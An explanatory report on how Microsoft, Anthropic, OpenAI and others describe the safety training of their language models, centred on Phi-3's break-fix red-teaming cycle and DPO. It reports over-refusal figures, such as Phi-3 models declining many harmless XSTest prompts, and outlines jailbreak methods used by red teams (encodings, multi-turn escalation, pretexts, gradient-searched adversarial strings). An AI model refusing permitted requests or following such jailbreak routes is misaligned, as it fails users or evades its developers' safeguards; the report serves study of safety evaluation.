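# How xAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft describe the safety training of their AI models

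## What a developer can say about safety training

Safety training is the work a developer does to make an AI model refuse harmful requests, stay honest or avoid other unwanted behaviour. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Developers differ a good deal in how much they publish about this work, and outsiders have little other information because companies usually keep the training data and unfinished versions of a model private.

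Microsoft (the Phi and MAI models), Amazon (Nova), xAI (Grok; the company has traded as SpaceXAI since July 2026) and the French company Mistral get less attention for their accounts of safety training than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These accounts appear in several kinds of document. The most common is the model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and limits; developers use the two names loosely. Some also publish a technical report, a longer paper on how they built the model and how it scored. Developers publish these documents partly by choice and partly because laws now require some of the information.

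### From pretrained model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word in a very large body of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of information, but it hasn't been taught how to respond to users. It may answer a question, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet. It will also tend to finish a scam email if it is given the opening.

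Post-training is all the training after pretraining that is meant to shape how the model answers and acts, and it includes safety training. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers it wants to a set of example prompts. The safety examples pair harmful requests with refusals. A careful developer also includes requests that only look alarming, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer, and pairs them with helpful answers, because a model trained only to refuse requests containing "kill" would refuse the computer question too.

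SFT only gives the model good answers to copy, so developers use preference training to teach it which of two plausible answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to a prompt and people rate them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. An AI model can also supply the ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers apply these methods to safety through the prompts they choose and the standard the raters apply. Raters who follow a refusal policy, meaning the developer's rules on which requests the model must decline, will rate a polite refusal above a well-written scam.

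Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a reward model. The developer assembles pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Microsoft used DPO in training its Phi-3 models.

The order varies between developers, and safety data can come in before any of these steps. A developer can remove dangerous material from the pretraining text or change the mix of that text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

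### Three layers that can each produce a refusal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message that will trick an elderly man into giving up his banking password, and the chatbot declines. Training may have done this: the weights make a refusal the likeliest reply. Or the system prompt may have done it. This is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message at the time of use, perhaps including a line about fraud. It changes behaviour without changing the model, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. Or an input filter, a separate classifier, may have blocked the request before the model answered at all, in which case the refusal reveals nothing about the model. (Some products check the answer on its way out as well.)

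Suppose that two companies each send 1,000 requests of this kind to their product and publish the same figure, a harmful answer in 20 cases, or 2%. At the first company, the trained model declines 980 of the requests without a system prompt or filter. At the second, the model on its own would write 600 of the messages, but the system prompt reduces that to 300 and the filter catches 280 of those.

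The difference appears when the layers are separated. A business that uses the model through an API, which lets other software connect to it, may supply its own system prompt. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has released, runs it without the developer's filter and with any instructions they choose. The first company's model would still refuse nearly all the requests, while the second company's would write more than half of the messages.

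Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives figures for one of these layers, the system prompt. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API with no system prompt, 96.34% of the answers were harmless, compared with 98.54% on claude.ai, the consumer site, with a near-final version of its system prompt. The share of answers that helped with the harm was therefore three-fifths lower on claude.ai, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The difference in safe behavior was larger in longer conversations about child safety, where the model behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of conversations without the prompt and 99% on claude.ai.

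Some of the gap may come from reasoning rather than the prompt, because Opus 5 always reasons at length before it answers on claude.ai, while the API figure averages runs with and without that reasoning. Neither set-up included the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

The effect of filters is clearest in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos goes to vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. If one product blocks a request for exploit code and the other fulfils it, training cannot account for the difference. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

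When a filter blocks a Fable 5.2 request, a different model replies, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The refusal or answer that the user reads may therefore come from a model with a different system card. Help Net Security also reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. That figure reflects the classifiers and the traffic they met, and is not evidence that the model learned to refuse less.

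The layers can also work together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom systems outside the model flag as potentially high risk. OpenAI has since given training and safeguards separate chapters in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but this only partly helps readers tell them apart. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests". OpenAI made this change after the models became easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of a refusal with specially written prompts. Taken alone, the statement could describe further training, a new system prompt or a change in how the systems flag users.

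### Six questions for a developer's documents

Most of what an outsider would want to know about a model's safety training comes down to six questions.

1. **Which rules or behaviours did the developer train?** The word "harmless" commits nobody to much. A list of forbidden categories is better, and a refusal policy that anyone can read is better still.
2. **What data did it use, and how much?** This includes who or what wrote the examples, since refusals written by specialists and refusals generated by another model may teach different habits.
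3. **Which training method did it use?** SFT, RLHF and DPO are the common answers, often in combination.
4. **At what stage did safety come in?** A developer may filter the pretraining text, mix safety examples into all of post-training, or add a separate round at the end.
5. **What changed, measured before and after?** A score for the finished model does not show what the training achieved. For that the developer has to test a version of the same model without the safety training.
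6. **Does the developer report the effect of training apart from prompts and filters?** A test on the bare model does this.

The last two are easy to confuse. A developer can turn off every filter, remove the system prompt and publish an accurate score for the model alone without showing how much of that score is due to safety training.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

It would be unfair to hold xAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft to a standard that no developer meets. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish some of the longest system cards in the industry, give only short accounts of training.

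The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, but its section on the training process has only one sentence about post-training. Anthropic writes that pretraining was followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", meant to produce an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should think and act. Anthropic does not name a method. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the sentence almost word for word, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training summary of the card that followed in November. Anthropic had given slightly more detail a year earlier. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions "a variety of techniques", including RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but not the order in which Anthropic applied them or the number of examples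 it used.

OpenAI's chapter on data and training for GPT-6 Astra has three short paragraphs, and the third is about comparing scores with older models. The only method OpenAI names there is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason before it answers. OpenAI says that reasoning allows its models to follow the guidelines it has set, an idea it has developed elsewhere and called deliberative alignment.

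Other chapters of the card contain more detail. Under robustness, OpenAI describes adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make the model follow malicious instructions. In its tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so memorised attacks alone cannot explain a high score. OpenAI also reports that it built its rules for users under 18 into post-training, and it names the areas they cover, from sexual content to eating disorders. In the PDF edition, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the alignment chapter opens with a section headed "Alignment Values Training". The chapter with "training" in its title is therefore a poor guide to what a card contains, both here and in other developers' cards.

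Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose the rules for their models fairly well. Anthropic links to its constitution and usage policy from the card, and OpenAI refers to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic lists the kinds of training data it uses but not the amounts. For Opus 4.5, it named web text, material from paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself, but it didn't specify which of this data was used for safety training.

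Both companies do best when they test the model without its surrounding safeguards. OpenAI ran its main safety tests "on the model without system-level safeguards", and warned that its jailbreak results measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Such tests can produce unflattering results, which is a reason to trust them a little more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent without production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, a weakness that filters might have hidden.

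Measurements before and after safety training are scarcer, although the companies have the means to make them. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it described for Opus 4.5 as having the harmlessness training removed. It uses them largely to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse, but the comparison occasionally also shows something about the training. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, it could measure the skill of the helpful-only version, while the fully trained model kept refusing the tasks. This shows that the training increased refusals, but not by how much. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic said the corresponding version had "reduced safety training", so some may have remained. OpenAI mostly reports gains over an earlier model. For example, it reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content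 rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, but successive models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

Both companies have also published research papers on training methods, some of them detailed, but a paper on a method does not establish how much of it went into a particular product, so a fair comparison has to be modest. A developer that names its training method in a single sentence discloses as much as Anthropic's 2025 card did, and more than the same passage did in 2026. A developer that reports how many safety examples it used, or the results of testing the same model with and without them, discloses more than either company's training summaries.

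A developer may have used a method that it does not mention. Anthropic's sentence on post-training refers to RLHF in the Opus 4.5 card but not in the Opus 5 card. The later card still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers, and RLHF relies on preference data, so outsiders can't tell whether the training changed or only the wording. A method that a developer does name may have played only a small part. "RLHF" can accurately describe a programme with millions of rated answers or a brief final pass over a few thousand.

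## Microsoft's Phi-3 safety post-training, step by step

Phi-3 is a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024 for anyone to download. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights, Phi-3-small 7 billion and Phi-3-medium 14 billion. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), a compressed copy of Phi-3-mini takes up about 1.8 GB and runs on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection. A copy running on a phone this way has no Microsoft filter in front of it, so whether it refuses a request depends heavily on its training.

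The technical report has only a short section on safety. Microsoft described the work at greater length in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, published in July 2024, and added results for the newer Phi-3.5 models in August. The paper remains the fullest account of safety training from any of the four developers, but it is dated. Microsoft compared Phi-3-mini with models such as GPT-3.5 and has since released Phi-4 and the MAI models.

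Microsoft calls its method a "break-fix" cycle. The training team assembles safety examples, trains the model on them, runs benchmark tests and picks a version to give to a red team, a group whose job is to make the model misbehave. The faults the red team finds help determine which examples the training team adds next, and the cycle starts again. Microsoft repeated the cycle several times and found that this addressed many more risks than a single training run typically can.

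### Collecting the safety examples

Microsoft started with public data, and it names two datasets of human preferences. Anthropic's researchers published the first in 2022 with their work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Jiaming Ji and colleagues published the second, BeaverTails, in 2023.

Microsoft modified this material before using it. It had GPT-4 write new responses and applied an "instruction conversion method" from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues. Microsoft doesn't explain the conversion, but the name suggests rewording prompts as direct commands, such as "Write a threatening letter" instead of "How do people write threatening letters?" Using GPT-4 probably had a larger effect. If GPT-4 wrote many of the refusals, Phi-3 learned to refuse roughly the same requests as GPT-4, so its refusals partly reflect OpenAI's judgement.

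Microsoft also built its own datasets to correct particular faults the red team had reported. It used each dataset either for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or as preference pairs, depending on which worked better.

The amount of safety data matters as well as its source. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, made Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests of ability. But models trained on too much safety data refused harmless prompts that looked a little like harmful ones. Microsoft doesn't report the percentage of safety examples it used for Phi-3.

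### Training on a mixture

Phi-3's post-training had two stages, SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Microsoft mixed safety examples into the general training data for both stages, rather than adding a separate round of safety training at the end. Microsoft says the SFT data covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, conversation, the model's identity and safety. The DPO data covered chat format, reasoning and "responsible AI", Microsoft's name for its work on harmful, unfair or otherwise unacceptable output. Microsoft used examples of unwanted behaviour as the rejected answers in DPO.

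Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer trains the model to earn a high reward but penalises it for drifting too far from the model it started as. The best possible solution to that trade-off has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

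Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. The trained model gives the answer with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the starting model gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises the probability of answers with a high reward and lowers the probability of those with a low reward.

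Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is very hard to compute, because it involves every answer the model could give. But it is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, and a preference depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate reward model. What remains is the DPO loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

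$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far training has changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer:

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

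- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Each item has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser).
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those items.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as SFT left it.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
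- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The input to $\sigma$, $\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l$, is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the model from the reference model, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

Suppose the prompt is the earlier request for a scam text message. The preferred answer is a polite refusal, and the rejected answer is the finished message. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both changes and the margin are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693.

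After some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 2 and that of the scam message has fallen by 3. The refusal is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the scam message about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$:

$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$$

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx -\log 0.6225 \approx 0.474$$

The default value of $\beta$ in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues is 0.1, but Microsoft doesn't state which value it used. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, so moving the model further from the reference could reduce the loss only slightly.

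The loss also determines how much each pair affects the weights. In the example, the pair's influence is proportional to 0.5 at the start and about 0.378 once the margin reaches 0.5. A pair counts for more if the model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary. When they used a simpler method without it to train a model to summarise forum posts, the model produced long strings of the word "when".

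DPO does not guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the refusal's log-probability stayed the same and the scam message's fell by 5, the loss would still be 0.474. The probability that message lost would move to other responses, which could include a differently worded scam that is in none of the training pairs. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the developer still has to test what the model writes.

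In the standard procedure, the developer samples both answers from the SFT model, so training acts on text the model is likely to write. Phi-3's own bad outputs fit this procedure well, but public datasets contain answers from other models, some of which Phi-3 might never have given.

### Choosing a version to attack

Microsoft ran quality and safety tests on every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). It also trained several candidates with different "data ablations", leaving out or changing part of the data to see what difference it made. It used the results to choose which candidates to send to the red team. Microsoft did not publish these results, which could have shown which datasets made the model safer.

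The safety tests included an internal Microsoft system in which GPT-4 simulates a hostile user over several turns and also grades the answers. In one of its five scenarios, the model has to base its answer on a supplied text. In the others, the simulated user asks for protected third-party content, asks the model to continue harmful text, asks it to summarize harmful text, or tries to get round its rules. A second test, XSTest, uses a public set of prompts to measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

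Microsoft also used two public benchmarks: ToxiGen, which measures whether a model can detect hate speech, and DecodingTrust, which covers risks such as bias and privacy. Microsoft notes that the DecodingTrust scores mostly reflect how well a model understands these risks, and don't measure its ability to write more desirable text. For example, a model could correctly label a paragraph as hateful and still write a similar one on request.

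### How the red team attacked

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the people who trained Phi-3, tested the model for hate speech, violence, sexual content, unfair or biased answers, harmful material about current events, and help with phishing or other cybersecurity threats. These categories did not necessarily match those in the training data, so the attacks partly tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of harm.

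The team played two kinds of adversary, each using both single prompts and longer conversations. The low-skilled adversary is an ordinary chatbot user who asks for harmful content outright, and the intermediate adversary actively tries to get around the model's guardrails.

| Adversary | Single prompt | Conversation of five or eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Direct requests in English | GPT-4, acting as an attacker bot, asks for harmful content |
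| Intermediate | The same requests in encodings such as base64, or inside well-known public jailbreaks | Testers get the model used to answering "yes", or start with innocent questions and escalate |

The team automated much of this work with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes the toolkit's components. One rewrites a prompt, for example by replacing letters with numbers. Another gives an attacker model an objective and lets it revise its messages based on the target's replies. A scorer then judges whether the attack worked. For Phi-3, the testers checked these scores by hand and corrected them where necessary.

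Microsoft chose its two adversaries to reflect the most common ways users might obtain harmful content. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out the most capable attackers. Anyone can download Phi-3's weights and use them to search for a string of characters that stops it from refusing. PyRIT supports one such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but Microsoft does not list it among the methods it used on Phi-3.

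The red team ran the same tests on Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3. Microsoft doesn't report the results, and its tables compare Phi-3 with other companies' models only on benchmarks.

### Turning faults into training data

Suppose the attacker bot claims to be preparing a course on email security and, by the fifth turn, has obtained a usable phishing email. The training team can write a refusal for that point in the conversation and pair it with the email as the rejected answer. The next round of DPO then makes the refusal more likely relative to the email, as in the calculation above. Microsoft doesn't publish a real example, but this one follows from its descriptions of building datasets from the red team's reports and using unwanted outputs as rejected answers.

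Microsoft decided what to fix using both failure counts and judgements made during red teaming about when the model might make users uncomfortable and whether they were likely to trust it. Such judgements can improve a model, but an outsider can't reconstruct them from the paper.

Microsoft developed the process on Phi-3-mini and then used it for Phi-3-small, Phi-3-medium and Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model that activates only some of its weights for each word. Microsoft put these three models through the same red-teaming process and used identical datasets, with "a slightly larger number of samples".

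### What the 75% reduction measures

Microsoft measured the cycle's overall effect by giving the red team's prompts to Phi-3 models before and after several rounds. It found 75% less harmful content afterwards, on average. Microsoft's Azure blog said that the method "significantly reduced harmful content by 75%", but did not mention that the figure was based on the red team's prompts.

Those prompts came from people trying to make the model fail. Microsoft warns that this inflates the percentages of harmful responses, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would see one. The 75% is also a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

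Microsoft shows the results for each harm category only in a chart and doesn't explain how it calculated the average. The method can make a large difference. If harmful responses fell from 40% to 4% in one category and from 5% to 2% in another, the average of the two reductions (90% and 60%) would be 75%. But if both categories had the same number of prompts, the total number of harmful responses would have fallen by 87%. The technical report also has a before-and-after chart for Phi-3-mini alone, again without the percentages in the text.

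A more serious problem is that the same prompts may have influenced the training. Microsoft used the red team's findings to create new training data, then measured progress with prompts the red team had used. It does not say whether it kept any of those prompts out of training. If it didn't, part of the improvement may come from Phi-3 learning those particular attacks. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, which used an attacker kept out of training, give better evidence of how a model handles attacks it hasn't been trained on.

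The comparison is still useful because Microsoft tested Phi-3 both with and without the safety work, which OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do in their system cards. The large reduction suggests that the cycle worked, at least against the kinds of attack it was meant to address.

Microsoft published a clearer comparison for Phi-3.5-Vision, a version of Phi-3.5 that accepts images, by scoring the model with and without safety post-training. Scores are out of 10, and higher is safer. The score rose most on VLGuard, a public benchmark, from 4.66 to 9.10. It rose from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM, also public, and from 7.06 to 8.16 on an internal test. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, still scored higher on RTVLM, at 6.81. Microsoft also found that the finished model still sometimes read out captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and described scam images containing disinformation.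 It attributed this partly to the ordinary training that had taught the model to read text in pictures.

The internal GPT-4 conversations produced less dramatic results. In the jailbreak scenario, the rate of harmful answers was 0.123 for Phi-3-mini, 0.107 for Phi-3-small and 0.111 for Phi-3-medium, compared with 0.150 for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model. Phi-3-mini refused 150 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and Phi-2 refused only three, yet Phi-3-mini's rate of harmful answers in the jailbreak scenario was only 18% lower. Training a model to refuse blunt requests may help little against a persistent user, or Phi-2 may have been too weak to write much that GPT-4 considered harmful.

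Microsoft described Phi-3's results in all five scenarios as better than or comparable to those of the other models. This is mostly fair but a little generous, because Llama 3 had a lower rate of harmful summaries (0.082) than any of the three Phi-3 models (0.100 to 0.112) and was much better than Phi-3-mini at keeping to the supplied text.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer as well as the 200 unsafe ones it should refuse. Many of the safe prompts resemble dangerous requests, so a model's score does not represent the share of everyday questions it would decline. Microsoft reports these results for the finished models:

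| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-mini refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts. Microsoft treats this as a familiar trade-off, because models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. But the trade-off can be less steep, since Llama 3 refused more unsafe prompts than either Phi-3-mini or Phi-3-medium and only six safe ones. Microsoft writes that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, but Phi-3-medium refused 31 safe prompts, about five times as many as Llama 3.

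Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium were trained on the same safety datasets, but Phi-3-small refused far more requests of every kind. The same data can evidently produce different behavior in different models, so even a complete list of a developer's safety data would not be enough to predict how a model will behave.

These figures don't show how much over-refusal the safety training caused, because Microsoft did not publish XSTest results for Phi-3 before the training. Phi-2, which hardly refuses anything, offers only a rough comparison because it is a different and smaller model. Microsoft also monitored general performance to check that safety training did not make the text worse, but it gives no before-and-after scores for this either.

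### Safety in other languages

Phi-3's SFT data began with English-only examples, and the original safety tests were mainly in English. The August additions covered more languages. Phi-3.5-mini continued harmful text at rates from 0.007 in German to 0.016 in Spanish, compared with 0.006 in English. Mistral-Nemo, a larger model from Mistral, had rates of 0.023 to 0.034 in the same seven languages.

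Refusals were less consistent. Microsoft tested them with XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts in each language, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was a refusal. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% of the prompts in German and 87.4% in French, but only 69.1% in Chinese and 60.0% in Japanese. Mistral-Nemo was similarly weak in Chinese and Japanese. A response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, so Phi-3.5-mini did not necessarily help with the other 40% of the Japanese prompts. The results suggest that refusal behavior learned largely in English carried over better to other European languages than to Chinese or Japanese.

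### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft answers some of the six questions set out earlier much better than others. It states clearly that it addressed safety in both parts of post-training. It also filtered the web text used for pretraining, but it describes this as a way of selecting educational material and does not claim that the filtering removed dangerous knowledge.

Microsoft names categories of harm, but it does not publish a refusal policy or show which requests within a category Phi-3 should refuse. For example, it identifies phishing as a concern but does not say whether Phi-3 should explain how a phishing email works to someone who wants to recognise one. This omission matters more because Phi-3 refused many harmless prompts.

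Microsoft names two of its public data sources and explains in general terms how it changed them. It does not give the number of safety examples, their share of the training mixture or the number of rounds in the cycle. It also does not release its own safety datasets or the red team's full set of prompts. Work by Bianchi and colleagues suggests that the share of safety examples matters.

It is also unclear which training methods Microsoft used for safety. The safety paper names only SFT and DPO. The model card for Microsoft's *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)* adds proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, and states that the three methods together were meant to improve instruction-following and safety. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but it may have used PPO only for Phi-3.5, or only for general skills.

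The published results appear to describe the trained models without added filters. Microsoft attributes the before-and-after difference to the break-fix cycle, and it recommends classifiers and careful prompts as additional measures for developers who build on Phi-3. It offers content filters for Phi-3 separately through Azure, its cloud service. Phi-3-mini gained support for system prompts only in a June 2024 update, so a hidden system prompt is unlikely to explain the original model's refusals. Still, Microsoft would have done better to state the test conditions outright.

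### Could an outsider repeat the work?

Outside researchers could repeat Microsoft's procedure on another open model, but they could not reproduce the original experiment. PyRIT, the DPO code, the main public datasets, XSTest and the other public benchmarks are all available. Researchers could use them to train a model on refusals, attack it with PyRIT and train it again on the failures. They could also test the finished Phi-3 models and check Microsoft's XSTest results.

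To check the 75% reduction, outside researchers would need the version of Phi-3 from before the safety training, but Microsoft released Phi-3-mini only after fine-tuning it for chat. They would also need the red team's prompts and Microsoft's criteria for harmful responses. A group that started from the same public datasets, but lacked Microsoft's in-house data and training settings, might get quite different results and would not know whether the data or the settings were responsible.

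Microsoft acknowledges that no single set of metrics can capture all of a model's risks, and warns that even after safety training, Phi-3 can still produce offensive content, reinforce stereotypes and invent facts. It expects weaker performance outside standard American English. The models can also be misused for fraud, spam or malware, and Microsoft advises developers to run their own tests and add safeguards suited to their product.

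Microsoft based its case for releasing the Phi-3 models partly on the success of their safety training. It also argued that larger and more capable models were already available, so Phi-3 would add little to the overall risk. This second argument would apply almost equally to a version of Phi-3 without any safety training.

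## What Microsoft published after Phi-3

Microsoft released Phi-4, a successor to Phi-3 with 14 billion weights, in December 2024. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) has only about a page on safety and refers readers to the Phi-3 safety paper for details of the test prompts and scoring. Microsoft again started from the same two public preference datasets, changed them in a way inspired by Bianchi and colleagues, and added its own. The red team found "several risky behaviors", which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. This procedure was similar to the break-fix cycle used for Phi-3, though Microsoft doesn't call it that.

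### Phi-4: a shorter account with more numbers

Phi-4's post-training began with SFT on about 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Microsoft lists safety among the subjects of this data but doesn't give its share. Two rounds of DPO followed, and Microsoft published counts for these, which it didn't do in the Phi-3 paper. The totals and shares below come from adding up those counts.

| DPO round | "Unknown + safety" examples | All examples | Share |
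|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pivotal tokens | 3,000 | 250,297 | 1.2% |
| Pairs judged by GPT-4o | 43,842 | 841,842 | 5.2% |

The "unknown" examples teach Phi-4 to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Microsoft doesn't count them separately from the safety examples, so the number that teach it to refuse harmful requests could be much smaller than the total.

The pivotal-token round targets single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. It requires answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding, so the method itself has little to do with safety. In the other round, GPT-4o scored answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 for accuracy, style and detail. Harmlessness was not one of the criteria, and a fluent scam message could score higher than a short refusal on at least two of them. Microsoft lists the safety pairs separately from the pairs chosen by these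 scores, so it may have labelled them differently, but it doesn't explain how it labelled them.

During post-training, the honesty training led Phi-4 to decline more and more questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that it rarely gets right. Its score ended up lower than before post-training, but Microsoft argued that the new behaviour was better for users.

Phi-4's safety results were mixed. In simulated conversations meant to make the model break its rules, it gave harmful answers at a rate of 0.073, compared with 0.111 for Phi-3-medium, which is the same size. It also reproduced protected third-party content less often (0.121 against 0.251). But when asked to continue harmful text, it produced seriously harmful output at a rate of 0.036, nearly three times Llama 3's 0.013 and higher than the rate for either version of Mistral 7B, which rarely refuses requests. Microsoft doesn't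 comment on this result.

Part of the difference from Phi-3 may also come from a change of judge. Microsoft says that GPT-4o played the user and graded the answers, but Phi-3's jailbreak scores are identical to those in the earlier paper, where GPT-4 did both jobs. Microsoft may have copied the old scores rather than rerun the test.

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested Phi-4 for two weeks and found that it behaved much like Phi-3. This time the team also used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack to find strings of characters that jailbreak Phi-3-medium, but those strings didn't work on Phi-4. That is encouraging, but Phi-4's weights are public, so a determined attacker would run the search on Phi-4 itself.

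In its safety section, Microsoft does not report how often Phi-4 refuses harmless requests, although such refusals had been a clear weakness of Phi-3. It also does not compare Phi-4 with and without safety training.

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes Phi-4-Multimodal, a later, smaller model that accepts images and speech as well as text. Microsoft left the language model's weights unchanged and trained additional modules for the new inputs. This should preserve the model's refusals of typed requests, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the same requests in a photograph or a recording.

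### Safety data for models that reason first

Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, writes a long chain of thought before its answer. Training such a model to refuse takes more than a prompt and a refusal, because the developer also needs an example of the reasoning between them. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe how Microsoft produced it:

1. Microsoft collected safety prompts, partly from the data for Phi-4.
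2. It added detailed safety guidelines to each prompt and had OpenAI's o3-mini write both the reasoning and the answer.
3. It removed the guidelines and trained Phi-4 to produce the reasoning and answer from the original prompt alone.

With the guidelines in its prompt, o3-mini might reason that writing a scam text message would help someone commit fraud, and then decline. Phi-4-reasoning learns to do the same without the guidelines in its prompt. Microsoft used a fixed system prompt during training, but it covers thorough reasoning and answer format and contains no safety rules.

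The guidelines covered subjects such as security and ethics, sensitive topics, and the limits of the model's knowledge. Microsoft published these headings without the rules under them. It says the whole SFT dataset contains more than 1.4 million prompts with answers, but doesn't say how many are safety examples.

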